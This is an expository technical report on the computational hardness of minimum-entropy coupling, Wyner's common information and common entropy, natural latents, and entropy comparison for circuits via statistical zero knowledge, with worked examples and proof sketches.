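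Kocaoglu and colleagues wanted to find out from observations alone whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Every joint distribution fits both directions, so they assumed that the noise is simple in the true direction. Their test estimates the least random noise E for Y = f(X,E) and the least random noise E′ for X = g(Y,E′). They infer that X is the cause if H(X) + H(E) is less than H(Y) + H(E′). On a public collection of real cause-and-effect pairs, the test was right 64% of the time. An established method had scored 63%, with a margin of error of ten points, so the two performed about equally well.

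They also considered measuring simplicity by the number of values E can take. If X and Y each take n values and the true noise takes fewer than n(n−1), this criterion almost always identifies the right direction when the probabilities are exact. But finding the smallest number of values is also NP-hard, and small sampling errors can change this number completely, whereas entropy is less sensitive to them. A later paper with the same main title, *Entropic Causal Inference* (2021), proved that when the entropy of the true noise stays constant as n grows, the noise entropy needed for the wrong direction typically grows with n, even with probabilities estimated from a finite sample.

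### A small example of the difficulty

Coupling the coin with the five-sided die shows why the problem is difficult. Any coupling has at least as much entropy as the die alone, 2.29 bits. It has exactly that much only if the die determines the coin, which requires dividing the faces into two sets with a probability of 1/2 each. That is possible here because 3/12 + 3/12 = 2/12 + 2/12 + 2/12 = 1/2.

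The standard fast method is the greedy algorithm of Kocaoglu and colleagues. At each step, it takes the largest remaining probability from each list, assigns the smaller of the two to that pair of outcomes, and subtracts it from both. The table shows both couplings, with probabilities in twelfths.

| | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Face 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, best coupling | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
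| Tails, best coupling | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Heads, greedy | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails, greedy | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The greedy algorithm links face 1 to heads, which leaves tails with more unassigned probability, so it links face 2 to tails. It then links face 3 to heads and face 4 to tails. Each side of the coin now has 1/12 left, so the algorithm has to split face 5 between them. The resulting coupling has an entropy of 2.46 bits. The algorithm could have avoided the split only by putting both large faces on the same side.

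Kovačević, Stanojević and Šenk (2013), in *On the Entropy of Couplings*, turned this into a general proof of hardness. Subset Sum asks whether some of the whole numbers d₁, …, d_n add up to a target s. Let D be the sum of all the numbers. The reduction couples the distribution P = (d₁/D, …, d_n/D) with the two-valued distribution (s/D, 1 − s/D). The lowest entropy of any such coupling equals H(P) exactly when no entry of P has to be split, which happens exactly when some of the numbers add up to s.

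If the second distribution has k equal entries instead of two, the same question becomes 3-Partition, so the problem is strongly NP-hard. With only two entries, the problem can be solved quickly unless the whole numbers involved are very large, as with Partition. This follows from the facts below, but it is not a published theorem. An optimal coupling in this case splits at most one entry of P, so an algorithm can try each entry as the one to split, list all the sums that the other entries can form, and choose the split that adds the least entropy.

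When the distributions of X and Y are both fixed, minimising H(X,Y), H(X|Y) or H(Y|X) and maximising I(X;Y) are all the same problem, which is hard. If only the distribution of X is fixed and Y may take any number of values, all four tasks are trivial, because Y can be a copy of X. If the number of values of Y is limited, minimising H(X,Y) or H(Y|X) is still trivial, but minimising H(X|Y) or maximising I(X;Y) is strongly NP-hard, as the first section noted. The opposite task of finding the most random coupling of two given distributions is trivial, because the answer is always to make the variables independent.

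### Exact solutions and membership in NP

A coupling can be drawn as a network whose points are the entries of both lists, with a link between two points whenever the coupling gives their combination a positive probability. In an optimal coupling, the links never form a closed loop. If they did, alternately adding and subtracting a small amount of probability around the loop would leave both lists unchanged, and because entropy is concave, doing this in one direction or the other would lower the coupling's entropy. Two lists of n entries have 2n points, and a network without loops on 2n points has at most 2n − 1 links.

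The same limit applies to more lists. Compton and colleagues show that m lists of n entries always have an optimal coupling with at most nm − m + 1 positive probabilities. For 20 lists of ten entries, the full joint table has 10²⁰ cells, but some optimal coupling gives positive probability to at most 181 of them.

For two lists, Compton and colleagues use the loop-free structure to search for the exact optimum by dynamic programming. Their algorithm builds the network from optimal solutions for smaller sets of points, which takes about 9ⁿ steps. On a laptop, it took about ten seconds to couple two lists of ten entries and more than two minutes for lists of eleven. Checking every corner of the set of couplings took more than two minutes for lists of seven.

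Kovačević and colleagues asked whether the decision problem "is there a coupling with entropy at most h?" is in NP. Compton and colleagues gave a partial answer. A corner of the set of couplings makes a short certificate, because it has few positive entries, all fractions of moderate length. Anyone can quickly check that these fractions add up to the given distributions. They must then compare the entropy with h, which is complicated by the irrational logarithms mentioned in the first section. Apart from that arithmetic, finding a coupling is no harder than other problems in NP.

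### The majorisation bound

Proving that an approximation is good without knowing the optimum requires a lower bound on the optimum. The first such bounds came from majorisation, a way of comparing how concentrated two distributions are. Distribution b majorises distribution a if, for every i, the i largest entries of b add up to at least as much as the i largest entries of a. Then a has at least as much entropy as b.

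A coupling cuts each entry of every list in the problem into pieces. Its i largest pieces come from at most i entries of any given list, so they can't add up to more than that list's i largest entries. Let z be the distribution whose i largest entries add up, for each i, to the smallest of these sums across the lists. No coupling is more concentrated than z, so none has less entropy than z.

Compton and colleagues use the lists (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as an example. The lists' running totals are 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 0.6, 0.8, 1. The smaller totals at each position are 0.5, 0.8, 1, so z is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Every coupling has at least the entropy of z, which is about 1.49 bits.

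Kocaoglu and colleagues had proved only that the greedy algorithm's result has an entropy of at most log₂ m + log₂ n bits, which could be far above the optimum when n is large. They also showed that for two lists the result is a local minimum, as did *Entropic Causality and Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2017). This property is weak, because every corner of the set of couplings is a local minimum. Leaving a corner makes some zero entry positive, and entropy rises infinitely steeply as an entry increases from zero.

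Cicalese and colleagues obtained the first constant guarantee for two lists. Their algorithm always produces a coupling with no more entropy than the list made by splitting each entry of z into two equal parts, which has exactly 1 bit more entropy than z. For m lists, the guarantee is log₂ m bits, rounded up. Rossi proved that the greedy algorithm also comes within 1 bit of the minimum for two lists, and Cheuk Ting Li found an algorithm that stays within 2 bits of the minimum for any number of lists.

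Compton (2022), in *A Tighter Approximation Guarantee for Greedy Minimum Entropy Coupling*, then proved that the greedy algorithm always comes within log₂ e, or 1.44, bits. Suppose it has already assigned a total probability u. The j largest entries of any list started with at least z₁ + … + z_j, so they still have at least that sum minus u, and one of them has at least a j-th of what remains. The next piece is therefore at least

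$$\max_j \frac{z_1+\dots+z_j-u}{j}.$$

If z has n equal entries and the pieces are no larger than this formula requires, each piece is 1/n of the remaining probability. The pieces then shrink geometrically, and their entropy is

$$\log_2 n+(n-1)\log_2\frac{n}{n-1},$$

which approaches log₂ n + log₂ e as n grows. For other lists z, Compton cuts each entry into geometrically shrinking pieces and compares the greedy coupling with the result.

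No algorithm can improve on 1.44 bits relative to the majorisation bound when there are many lists, because the optimum itself can be that far above the bound. Compton's example couples all possible distributions on n values at once. When n = 2, this means finding a single random source that can imitate every biased coin. The best source has outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The binary digits of a coin's bias show which outcomes should count as heads. The source has an entropy of 2 bits, but z is just a fair coin, so the majorisation bound is only 1 bit. For larger n, the gap is the second term in the formula above, which approaches 1.44 bits. (The example uses infinitely many distributions, but a fine enough finite selection gives almost the same gap.)

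### The profile bound

Compton, Katz and colleagues went further by using a fact that the majorisation bound leaves out. An entry of size 0.1 can only be made of pieces no larger than 0.1. For the lists (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), this leads to the following restrictions on every coupling:

- Because of the 0.1 in the first list, a probability of at least 0.1 is in pieces no larger than 0.1.
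- Because of the two entries of 0.2 in the second list, at least 0.4 is in pieces no larger than 0.2.
- Because of the 0.4 and the 0.1 in the first list, at least 0.5 is in pieces no larger than 0.4.
- No piece is larger than 0.5.

A piece of size s contributes log₂(1/s) bits per unit of probability. The entropy is therefore at least

$$0.1\log_2\frac1{0.1}+0.3\log_2\frac1{0.2}+0.1\log_2\frac1{0.4}+0.5\log_2\frac1{0.5}=1.66\text{ bits}.$$

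Compton and colleagues call this the profile bound. It is sometimes lower than the majorisation bound. For the lists (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), the profile bound is 1.83 bits and the majorisation bound is 1.89 bits.

A combined bound, at least as high as both, is the least entropy that a list of whole pieces can have while satisfying the restrictions. In the example with three entries each, at most 0.6 of the probability can be in pieces larger than 0.2. A piece of 0.5 leaves only 0.1 of this, which is too little for another piece larger than 0.2. The list with the least entropy is (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), at 1.76 bits. The greedy algorithm finds a coupling with exactly these pieces, which is optimal because its entropy equals the combined bound.

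The profile bound is also much better on the example that limits the majorisation bound. For the coupling of all distributions on n values, the profile bound is log₂ n + (1 − 1/n) log₂ e. For n = 2, this is 1.72 bits, while the majorisation bound is 1 bit and the optimum is 2 bits. The gap between the profile bound and the optimum shrinks to zero as n grows.

With the profile bound, the guarantee for two lists falls from 1 bit to 0.53. The proof follows the sum of two quantities, the entropy contributed by the pieces chosen so far and the profile bound for what remains of the lists. At the start, this sum is the profile bound for the whole problem, and at the end it is the entropy of the greedy coupling. Suppose the largest remaining entries are p and q, with p ≤ q. The greedy algorithm creates a piece of size p and leaves q − p of the larger entry. This leftover can force some probability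 into smaller pieces than before. With r = (q − p)/p, the sum rises by at most

$$p\,r\log_2\frac1r$$

bits if r is below 1, and not at all otherwise. The largest value of r log₂(1/r) is (log₂ e)/e, or about 0.53, which it reaches at r = 1/e. The pieces p add up to 1, so the total rise is at most 0.53 bits.

For more lists, the same argument gives a guarantee that grows towards 1.44 bits, but a separate argument limits it to (1 + log₂ e)/2, about 1.22 bits. The table compares this guarantee with those of Cicalese and colleagues (second column) and Li (third column).

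| Number of lists, m | log₂ m, rounded up | 2 − 2^(2−m) | Greedy algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.88 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 7 | 2.00 | 1.22 |

For two lists, the greedy algorithm's guarantee is better than any that could be proved for Li's algorithm or the one by Cicalese and colleagues. Compton and colleagues found a pair of lists for which both of those algorithms miss the optimum by 0.63 bits.

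On the worst known pair of distributions, the greedy algorithm's coupling has 0.40 bits more entropy than the best one. The first distribution is 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and so on, halving from 0.3 onwards. The second has the same halving sequence but two entries of 0.2 in place of the 0.4. The best coupling splits the 0.4 into the two 0.2s. The greedy algorithm links the 0.4 to the 0.3 instead, and the mismatch carries through the rest of the entries, so that it ends up cutting one of the 0.2s into 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. For more than two distributions, the largest known excess is 0.71 bits, well below the proved limit of 1.22.

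### An approximation scheme for a fixed number of lists

These results left open whether some constant error was the best any fast algorithm could achieve. *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (Compton, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds a coupling within ε bits of the optimum in polynomial time, for any fixed number m of lists and any fixed error ε, however small.

The algorithm first rounds the probabilities so that they take few different values. It splits each probability into a piece of a permitted size and a much smaller remainder, then repeats this on the remainder until what is left is negligible. The permitted sizes are so closely spaced that the splitting adds very little entropy.

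Even after rounding, dynamic programming would be too slow if its table had to record how many entries of each size remain in each list. Entries as small as a power of 1/n can still matter, so the number of permitted sizes grows with log n, and the table grows faster than any fixed power of n.

Compton's algorithm therefore processes entries from largest to smallest, covering a limited range of sizes at a time. If M is the largest remaining entry, the table records only entries between M and a fixed fraction of M, because the algorithm has already processed all the larger entries and none of the smaller ones. The number of permitted sizes in this range does not depend on n, so the table has polynomial size.

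The window causes a problem when a large entry must be linked to many tiny ones. For example, if one list has 10 equal entries and the other has a million, the entries of the first are far too large to share a window with those of the second. To solve this, the algorithm can repeatedly cut the largest entry in half until the pieces are small enough.

Halving an entry can add entropy, because the cut may go through a piece of the optimal coupling. The proof uses a halving only when the optimal coupling divides the entry into many small pieces. At most one of those pieces straddles the middle, and cutting it adds at most as many bits as its probability. The many other pieces limit the total increase, so all the halvings together add at most $\eta m2^{m+4}$ bits, where η is the algorithm's precision parameter. Once the remaining entries are tiny, the algorithm couples them greedily, and they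 contribute little entropy however they are coupled.

For m lists of n entries and an error of ε bits, the running time is at most n raised to a power proportional to

$$\frac{m^7\,2^{6m}\,\log_2^4(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For two lists and an error of 0.1 bits, this expression is 128 × 4,096 × 121.8 × 100, or about 6.4 billion, before multiplying by the hidden constant. Even for lists with two entries, 2 to that power has 1.9 billion digits. The hidden constant is also large. The proof sets η to about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in this case, which makes the bound on the exponent more than 10¹⁸.

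Compton describes the scheme as too slow for most applications and expects the exact algorithms to sometimes be faster. Even without the hidden constant, n to the power 6.4 billion is larger than 9ⁿ for lists with fewer than about 70 billion entries. The scheme matters because it shows that coupling two distributions is not APX-hard, unlike the grouping problem with a general target.

A much faster scheme may exist, but its running time can't be polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless P = NP. This report derives that limit from the reduction from 3-Partition. If the numbers add up to D and can't be perfectly divided into triples, every coupling must split some entry. In an optimal coupling all the pieces are multiples of 1/D, so the split adds at least 2/D bits. An algorithm that reached an error of 1/D in time polynomial in n and D would detect this difference. It would therefore solve 3-Partition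 in polynomial time whenever D is polynomial in n, and the problem is NP-hard even with that restriction.

### Coupling many distributions

The scheme's exponent grows exponentially with the number of lists. For ten lists and an error of 0.1 bits, the expression above exceeds 10²⁹. If the number of lists is part of the input, Compton's algorithm no longer runs in polynomial time, and he expects that a polynomial scheme would need an entirely new approach. It is open whether such a scheme exists or whether coupling many distributions is APX-hard, and Compton does not conjecture either way.

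Finding the least noise behind a random function usually means coupling many distributions, one for each value of X. The best guarantee for that case is still the greedy algorithm's 1.22 bits. The algorithm is fast, taking about m²n log n steps. *Learning from Totally Unpaired Data via Minimum Conditional Entropy Coupling* (2026) uses it in methods for matching two kinds of data that were never observed together.

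The greedy algorithm may overestimate the noise in one direction of the causal test by up to 1.22 bits while getting the other direction exactly right. So if the two totals differ by more than 1.22 bits, the direction with the lower total does need less entropy, assuming that the probabilities are accurate. A smaller difference might be due to the algorithm's error. When only the amount of noise matters, not the coupling itself, Compton and colleagues recommend calculating the profile bound instead, which is faster and has the same worst-case error.

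## How hard is it to find the smallest variable that explains a correlation?

In a coupling problem, we are given the distributions of X and Y and choose their joint distribution. Here the joint distribution is given, and the task is to find the variable W that explains the correlation between X and Y while carrying the least information. W explains the correlation if X and Y are independent once W is known. For example, ice cream sales and sunburn cases rise and fall together, but they might be unrelated among days with the same weather, in which case the weather explains the correlation.

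Aaron Wyner measured this in 1975 by the mutual information between W and the pair. Kumar, Li and El Gamal later used the entropy of W instead:

$$J=\min_W I(X,Y;W),\qquad G=\min_W H(W),$$

where both minima are over all W that make X and Y independent given W. J is called Wyner's common information and G the common entropy. Both describe how much randomness two machines must share if each then produces its own variable without further contact. G applies when they produce a single pair with exactly the right distribution. J is the amount per pair when they produce long runs and may make a vanishingly small error. In October 2026, Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to compute*, proved that both quantities are NP-hard to compute from an explicit table.

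Some explanation always exists, because W can simply be a copy of X. Once X is known it is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. The same is true of Y, so

$$I(X;Y)\le J\le G\le\min\{H(X),H(Y)\}.$$

The following table, which Bruno and Vaccaro use as an example, shows how J and G can differ.

| | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
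| X = 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |

Here I(X;Y) is 0.333 bits, because Y determines X one time in three. The fallback W = X has a size of 1 bit by either measure. Another W uses a coin flip. If Y is 1 or 2 and the coin lands heads, W is "either". Otherwise, W is X. Given "either", all four combinations of X and Y in the first two columns are equally likely, so X and Y are independent. The three values of W each have probability 1/3, so H(W) is 1.585 bits. But W depends on the coin flip two times in three, so I(X,Y;W) is only 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

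### Why each value of W is a rectangle

Each value w contributes a piece P(w)P(x|w)P(y|w), and the pieces add up to the table. A piece is positive exactly where both the row and the column are possible given w, so its positive entries form a rectangle, meaning every combination of some set of rows with some set of columns, which need not be adjacent. Since no piece has negative entries, a zero in the table must be zero in every piece, so each rectangle covers only positive entries of the table. Conversely, any way of splitting the table into pieces of this product form defines a valid W. The fallback W = X splits it into rows.

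In the example, we can check that 0.918 bits is the minimum because every rectangle lies either within one row or within the first two columns. We assign a code length of 2 bits to each positive entry in the first two columns and 1 bit to each of the other two. A binary code with these lengths exists for each row (2, 2 and 1) and for the shared block (2, 2, 2 and 2), so one exists for every rectangle. Given W, describing X and Y therefore takes at most 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 1.667 bits on average. Without W it takes 2.585 bits, so W must supply at least 0.918 bits.

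The common entropy of the same table is 1 bit, so the coin does not help there. The values of W fall into three groups: those only in the first row, those only in the second, and those that span both. Merging the values within each group never raises H(W), so three values are enough. If the shared value takes probabilities c₁ and c₂ from the two rows, the three probabilities are 1/2 − c₁, 1/2 − c₂ and c₁ + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are at most 1/3. Entropy is concave, so its minimum is at one of the four points where c₁ and c₂ are each 0 or 1/3, which give 1, 1.46, 1.46 and 1.25 bits.

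### The reduction from maximum edge biclique

Suppose a table of zeros and ones records which people have seen which films. Maximum edge biclique is the problem of deciding whether there is a group of people who have all seen every film on some list, with the number of people times the number of films at least k. Such a group and list form a rectangle of at least k ones in the table. Peeters proved in 2003 that the problem is NP-complete.

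Bruno and Vaccaro first pad the table so that each of its n rows contains exactly d = k − 1 ones. (If a single row or column already has k ones, the answer is yes and no padding is needed.) Each new column contains a single one, so it cannot be part of a rectangle with more than one row. The problem is now to decide whether some rectangle contains more than d ones. Dividing every entry by the total number of ones, N = nd, gives a probability table for which W = X reveals log₂ n bits.

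If no rectangle has more than d ones, W = X is optimal. Knowing any W narrows the pair to at most d entries, leaving at most log₂ d bits of uncertainty. The pair has log₂ N bits of entropy, so W carries at least log₂ N − log₂ d = log₂ n bits, which is the amount X carries.

If a larger rectangle exists, a better W starts from W = X and moves a small fraction t of the probability of every entry in the rectangle to a new value. As in the same authors' clique reduction for the bottleneck, the gain is proportional to t and the loss to t². With t = 1/(2(d+1)), the new W reveals less than

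$$\log_2 n-\frac1{4N^2}\ \text{bits}.$$

Computing J to within 1/(8N²) bits would therefore reveal whether the rectangle exists, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = NP.

### Why common entropy needs copies and private columns

The small table above has n = 2 and d = 3 and contains a rectangle of four ones, yet G is still 1 bit. The same construction therefore cannot prove that G is hard to compute. A slightly larger rectangle is enough to lower I(X,Y;W) because that quantity excludes the randomness in choosing W given X and Y, which H(W) includes. Bruno and Vaccaro show that a new value of W always lowers H(W) if its probability is more than e ≈ 2.718 times that of a full row. A rectangle of d + 1 ones has only (d+1)/d times the probability of a row.

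The solution is to replace each row with T identical copies, where T is at least 16(d+1). A rectangle of d + 1 ones then grows to T(d+1) entries. But the T copies of a single row also form a rectangle, with Td entries, and grouping them would lower the entropy whether or not the original table has a large rectangle.

To prevent this, each copy gets a private column with one positive entry, about Td/e times as large as an ordinary entry. No rectangle with several rows can contain this entry, so every row needs its own value of W. The private entries also make each row heavier, so grouping Td entries no longer lowers the entropy, while grouping T(d+1) entries still does.

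In the small example, T is 64 and each private entry counts as 71 ordinary ones, so the table has 128 rows and 132 columns. Each row weighs 74 units. The 64 copies of one original row have 192 ordinary entries, just below 71e ≈ 193, so grouping them does not help. The shared rectangle has 256 entries, more than 74e ≈ 201, so giving it its own value lowers H(W) from 7 bits to 6.990. In general the drop is more than 1/N, where N is the number of positive entries, so approximating G to within 1/(2N) bits is NP-hard.

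### How much approximation the proofs exclude

For a table with 10,000 positive entries, the theorems show that it is hard to achieve errors as small as about a billionth of a bit for J and 0.00005 bits for G. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether a fixed error, such as 0.01 bits, is also hard to achieve. They also call for efficient algorithms with a proved error bound.

Both reductions produce tables with many zeros, which may be unusual in practice. Bruno and Vaccaro therefore replace the zeros with small probabilities that sum to $2^{-16}L^{-9}$, where L is the number of entries in the whole table. They prove that this changes J and G by at most 1/(16L²), too little to close the gap between the two cases. Both problems remain NP-hard on tables without zeros, and the excluded errors become 1/(16L²) for J and 8/L for G. But when L is 10,000, the added probability is about 10⁻⁴¹, so these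 tables are hardly more realistic than those with zeros. It is unknown whether the problems are hard when all entries are of similar size.

Some special cases have formulas. If X is a fair coin and Y differs from it one time in ten, the best W is another fair coin, and X and Y are independent noisy copies of it, each wrong 5.3% of the time. J is then 0.873 bits, while I(X;Y) is 0.531 bits. Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues called the optimisation for more than two variables "apparently intractable" in *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables* (2016), ten years before the proof.

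### Natural latents

The same independence condition appears in agent foundations, the theoretical study of how agents model the world and make decisions. Two agents may make identical predictions about X and Y but explain them with different internal variables, called latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, whatever latent the other uses to explain the correlation. They prove that this requires a latent Λ with two properties:

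- Mediation: X and Y are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X alone determines Λ, and so does Y alone.

They call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X and Y are the detailed states of two distant portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to measure the temperature approximately, and given the temperature, the two states are approximately independent.

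Mediation is Wyner's condition, and adding redundancy makes Λ the smallest variable that explains the correlation. Suppose Λ = f(X) = g(Y), and let W be any other variable that explains it. Given W, f(X) and g(Y) are independent but always equal, so they must be constant for each value of W. W therefore determines Λ and carries at least as much information. It follows that J, G and I(X;Y) all equal H(Λ). Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee, because the other agent might use X or Y itself as its latent.

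### Does the hardness result carry over?

Exact natural latents are easy to find when they exist, so this difficulty does not carry over to them. Linking each value of X to every value of Y that can occur with it divides the table into connected blocks. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that any variable computable from X alone and from Y alone must be constant within each block, a result of Gács and Körner from 1973. The block label is therefore the only candidate for an exact natural latent, apart from renaming. An algorithm can find the blocks and test whether X and Y are independent within each one in time roughly proportional to the size of the table. J and G are thus hard to compute only on tables without an exact natural latent.

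Most tables are of this kind. If X and Y are copies of one fair coin, the coin is a natural latent. If Y is instead replaced by a fresh coin flip 1% of the time, all four combinations become possible, and no informative variable is computable from both sides, although I(X;Y) is still 0.955 bits. Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow small errors. One can measure the mediation error by I(X;Y|Λ) and the two redundancy errors by I(Λ;Y|X) and I(Λ;X|Y). *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives an identity that connects them:

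$$I(\Lambda;Y|X)+I(\Lambda;X|Y)=I(X,Y;\Lambda)-I(X;Y)+I(X;Y|\Lambda).$$

With no mediation error, the smallest possible total redundancy error is therefore J − I(X;Y). Since I(X;Y) is easy to compute from the table, finding this minimum is exactly as hard as finding J. So the hardness result carries over if the latent must explain the correlation completely and be as redundant as possible. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell instead measure redundancy by H(Λ|X) and H(Λ|Y). The minimum of the sum of these two terms is also NP-hard to compute, because the explanations that matter in the common entropy proof are functions of X and Y, and for these the sum is H(Λ) − I(X;Y). Both conclusions are inferred from Bruno and Vaccaro's proofs and are not published theorems. They rule out only the same tiny errors, and they do not settle the case where all three errors may be positive.

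For two Gaussian variables, the whole trade-off has a formula. If their correlation is ρ and the latent leaves a correlation of r unexplained, the smallest redundancy error on each side is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}.$$

When ρ is close to 1, a variable that explains the whole correlation (r = 0) has a redundancy error of almost half a bit on each side. For a variable that leaves a correlation of r = 0.5 unexplained, the redundancy and mediation errors are both about 0.21 bits.

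### How researchers look for natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's *Calculating natural latents via resampling* (2024) considers how to find a natural latent without guessing it first. They would like the best possible trade-off between the errors, but say "it's a pain to get an actual pareto optimum". Their method instead draws a new value for every variable from its distribution given all the others. If each variable consists of a shared latent plus its own noise, this step keeps the latent and replaces the noise, so the list of new values can serve as the latent.

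They prove that the errors of this list are at most a constant multiple (7 or 9) of those of any other latent, so if the list has large errors, no good natural latent exists. The proof needs at least three variables, so it does not cover the two-variable problem. In a test on Gaussian variables, the new values had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits, compared with 2.139 for the latent that generated the data. The calculation takes polynomial time for an explicit table. This is compatible with the hardness results, which concern differences much smaller than a factor of 7 or 9.

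*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes maximising the sum of the information that Λ carries about each variable while keeping H(Λ) low, and calls this "likely computationally easier" than working with the two conditions directly. This objective resembles that of the deterministic information bottleneck, whose standard iterative algorithm can get stuck at poor solutions, so changing the objective does not by itself make the search easy.

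A latent that contains private randomness can satisfy the conditions in their mutual information form, but X and Y cannot determine it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) argued that whenever such a latent exists, a nearly deterministic one exists with comparable errors. One step of the proof was invalid, and *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof in August 2026. The 2025 post describes random latents as "relatively easy to test for" in data, because one can search for triples of variables in which any one explains the correlation between the other two, but its argument gives no procedure for finding the deterministic latent. A comment on the 2026 post points out that a coin flip can mix two random latents, so the errors they can achieve form a convex set, while partitions achieve only finitely many points.

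## Can anyone check how much information a function carries?

Someone who is given a function only has to measure how much information it carries, not search for the function. If the input distribution and the encoder are explicit tables, the measurement is a sum of terms like p log p, which a computer can calculate to twenty decimal places in one pass through the tables. Measuring is much harder when the function is a program whose table would be too long to write down, or when only samples of its inputs and outputs are available.

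### Comparing two entropies exactly

Even with tables, twenty decimal places may not show which of two entropies is larger, because both may have the same first twenty digits. Suppose an encoder divides N equally likely inputs into groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on. Its entropy is

$$H(T)=\log_2 N-\frac1N\log_2\left(n_1^{n_1}\,n_2^{n_2}\cdots\right),$$

so of two encoders for the same inputs, the one with the larger product has the lower entropy. With eight inputs, groups of sizes 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give the product 4⁴ = 256. Four groups of two give 2² × 2² × 2² × 2², which is also 256, so both encoders reveal exactly 2 bits. But if N has a hundred digits, the products can have more than 10¹⁰⁰ digits, and no computer can write them out.

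Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2013) showed in *A note on the complexity of comparing succinctly represented integers* that a fast algorithm can still check whether two such products are equal. The algorithm repeatedly finds a base on one side that shares a divisor greater than 1 with a base on the other, splits off that divisor and cancels it as many times as possible. The products are equal exactly when everything cancels.

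If the products differ, calculating both logarithms to more and more digits will eventually show which is larger, but nobody knows how many digits this can take. *On the Order of Power Series and the Sum of Square Roots Problem* (2023) explains that the number depends on how close to zero a non-zero sum of logarithms can be. For ten logarithms, a 1993 theorem by Baker and Wüstholz guarantees an answer only after more than 10³⁸ digits. Etessami and colleagues note that the comparison takes polynomial time if the number of terms is fixed. It would also take polynomial time for any number of terms if either the Lang–Waldschmidt conjecture or Baker's refinement of the ABC conjecture, both in number theory, holds. According to *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025), no known polynomial-time algorithm works without such a conjecture.

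Either conjecture would also make the threshold version of minimum-entropy coupling NP-complete, because Compton and colleagues left only this arithmetic in doubt.

In practice, near-ties are rare and a few digits are usually enough. *Spectral Optimization for Absolutely PPT States* (2026), a paper on quantum states, proves six comparisons between entropies by bounding every logarithm between two fractions and calculating with the fractions exactly. The resulting intervals do not overlap, which proves each comparison without rounding error.

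### Programs instead of tables

A function of a 1,000-bit input has a table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, but the program that computes it may be short. Complexity theorists represent such a program as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, and feed it uniformly random bits. The circuit then determines the entropy of its output, H(T). Because the circuit is deterministic, H(T) equals I(X;T), the information the output carries about the input.

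An example from number theory shows how a program's entropy can be hard to determine. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and build a fixed number x into the program. The program picks a random number r that has no factor in common with N, and flips a coin. On tails it outputs the remainder of r² after division by N, and on heads the remainder of x·r². If x is itself the remainder of a square, the output is a random square whichever way the coin lands. If not, heads produces only non-squares, so the output is spread over twice as many values and has exactly 1 bit more entropy. For N = 15, the outputs are 1 and 4 when x = 4, but 1, 2, 4 and 8 when x = 2. When N has a thousand digits and x is suitably chosen, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to tell whether x is the remainder of a square without knowing the prime factors.

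Two standard problems capture the general task:

- **Entropy difference:** given two circuits whose entropies differ by more than 1 bit, decide which is higher.
- **Entropy approximation:** given a circuit and a whole number k, decide whether its entropy is above k + 1 or below k − 1, when one of these is true.

Their difficulty is tied to zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a checker of a claim without revealing anything else. Suppose a prover who knows the factors of N wants to show that x is not a square, which would mean that the program above has the higher entropy. The checker runs the program, keeps the coin flip secret and sends the output to the prover, who must say whether the coin landed heads. If x were a square, heads and tails would produce the same distribution, so the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be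 less than one in a million. A checker who follows the rules learns nothing beyond the claim, because they already know the result of every coin flip.

The class SZK (statistical zero knowledge) contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof of this kind. The checker must run in polynomial time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. When the answer is "yes", the checker must be able to simulate the conversation almost perfectly without the prover. In the non-interactive class NISZK, the prover and checker see the same string of random bits, and the prover then sends a single message.

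Goldreich and Vadhan (1998), in *Comparing Entropies in Statistical Zero-Knowledge with Applications to the Structure of SZK*, proved that entropy difference is complete for SZK, meaning that it belongs to SZK and every other problem in SZK reduces to it. A fast algorithm for comparing the entropies of circuits would therefore solve every problem in the class, including one equivalent to the discrete logarithm, which many encryption systems rely on being hard. Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan (1999), in *Can Statistical Zero Knowledge be made Non-Interactive?*, proved that entropy approximation is complete for NISZK. They also showed that SZK contains problems that no fast randomised algorithm can solve if and only if NISZK does, so the two entropy problems are either both easy or both hard.

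Allowing large errors does not make the task easier, whereas most of the NP-hardness results in earlier sections rule out only tiny errors. If 10,000 copies of a circuit run on independent inputs, their combined output has 10,000 times the entropy of a single copy's output. A method that estimates the combined entropy to within 100 bits would therefore give the original circuit's entropy to within 0.01 bits. Goldreich and Vadhan note in *On the complexity of computational problems regarding distributions (a survey)* that the problem is equally hard even if the allowed error grows like $n^{0.99}$, where n is the size of the instance.

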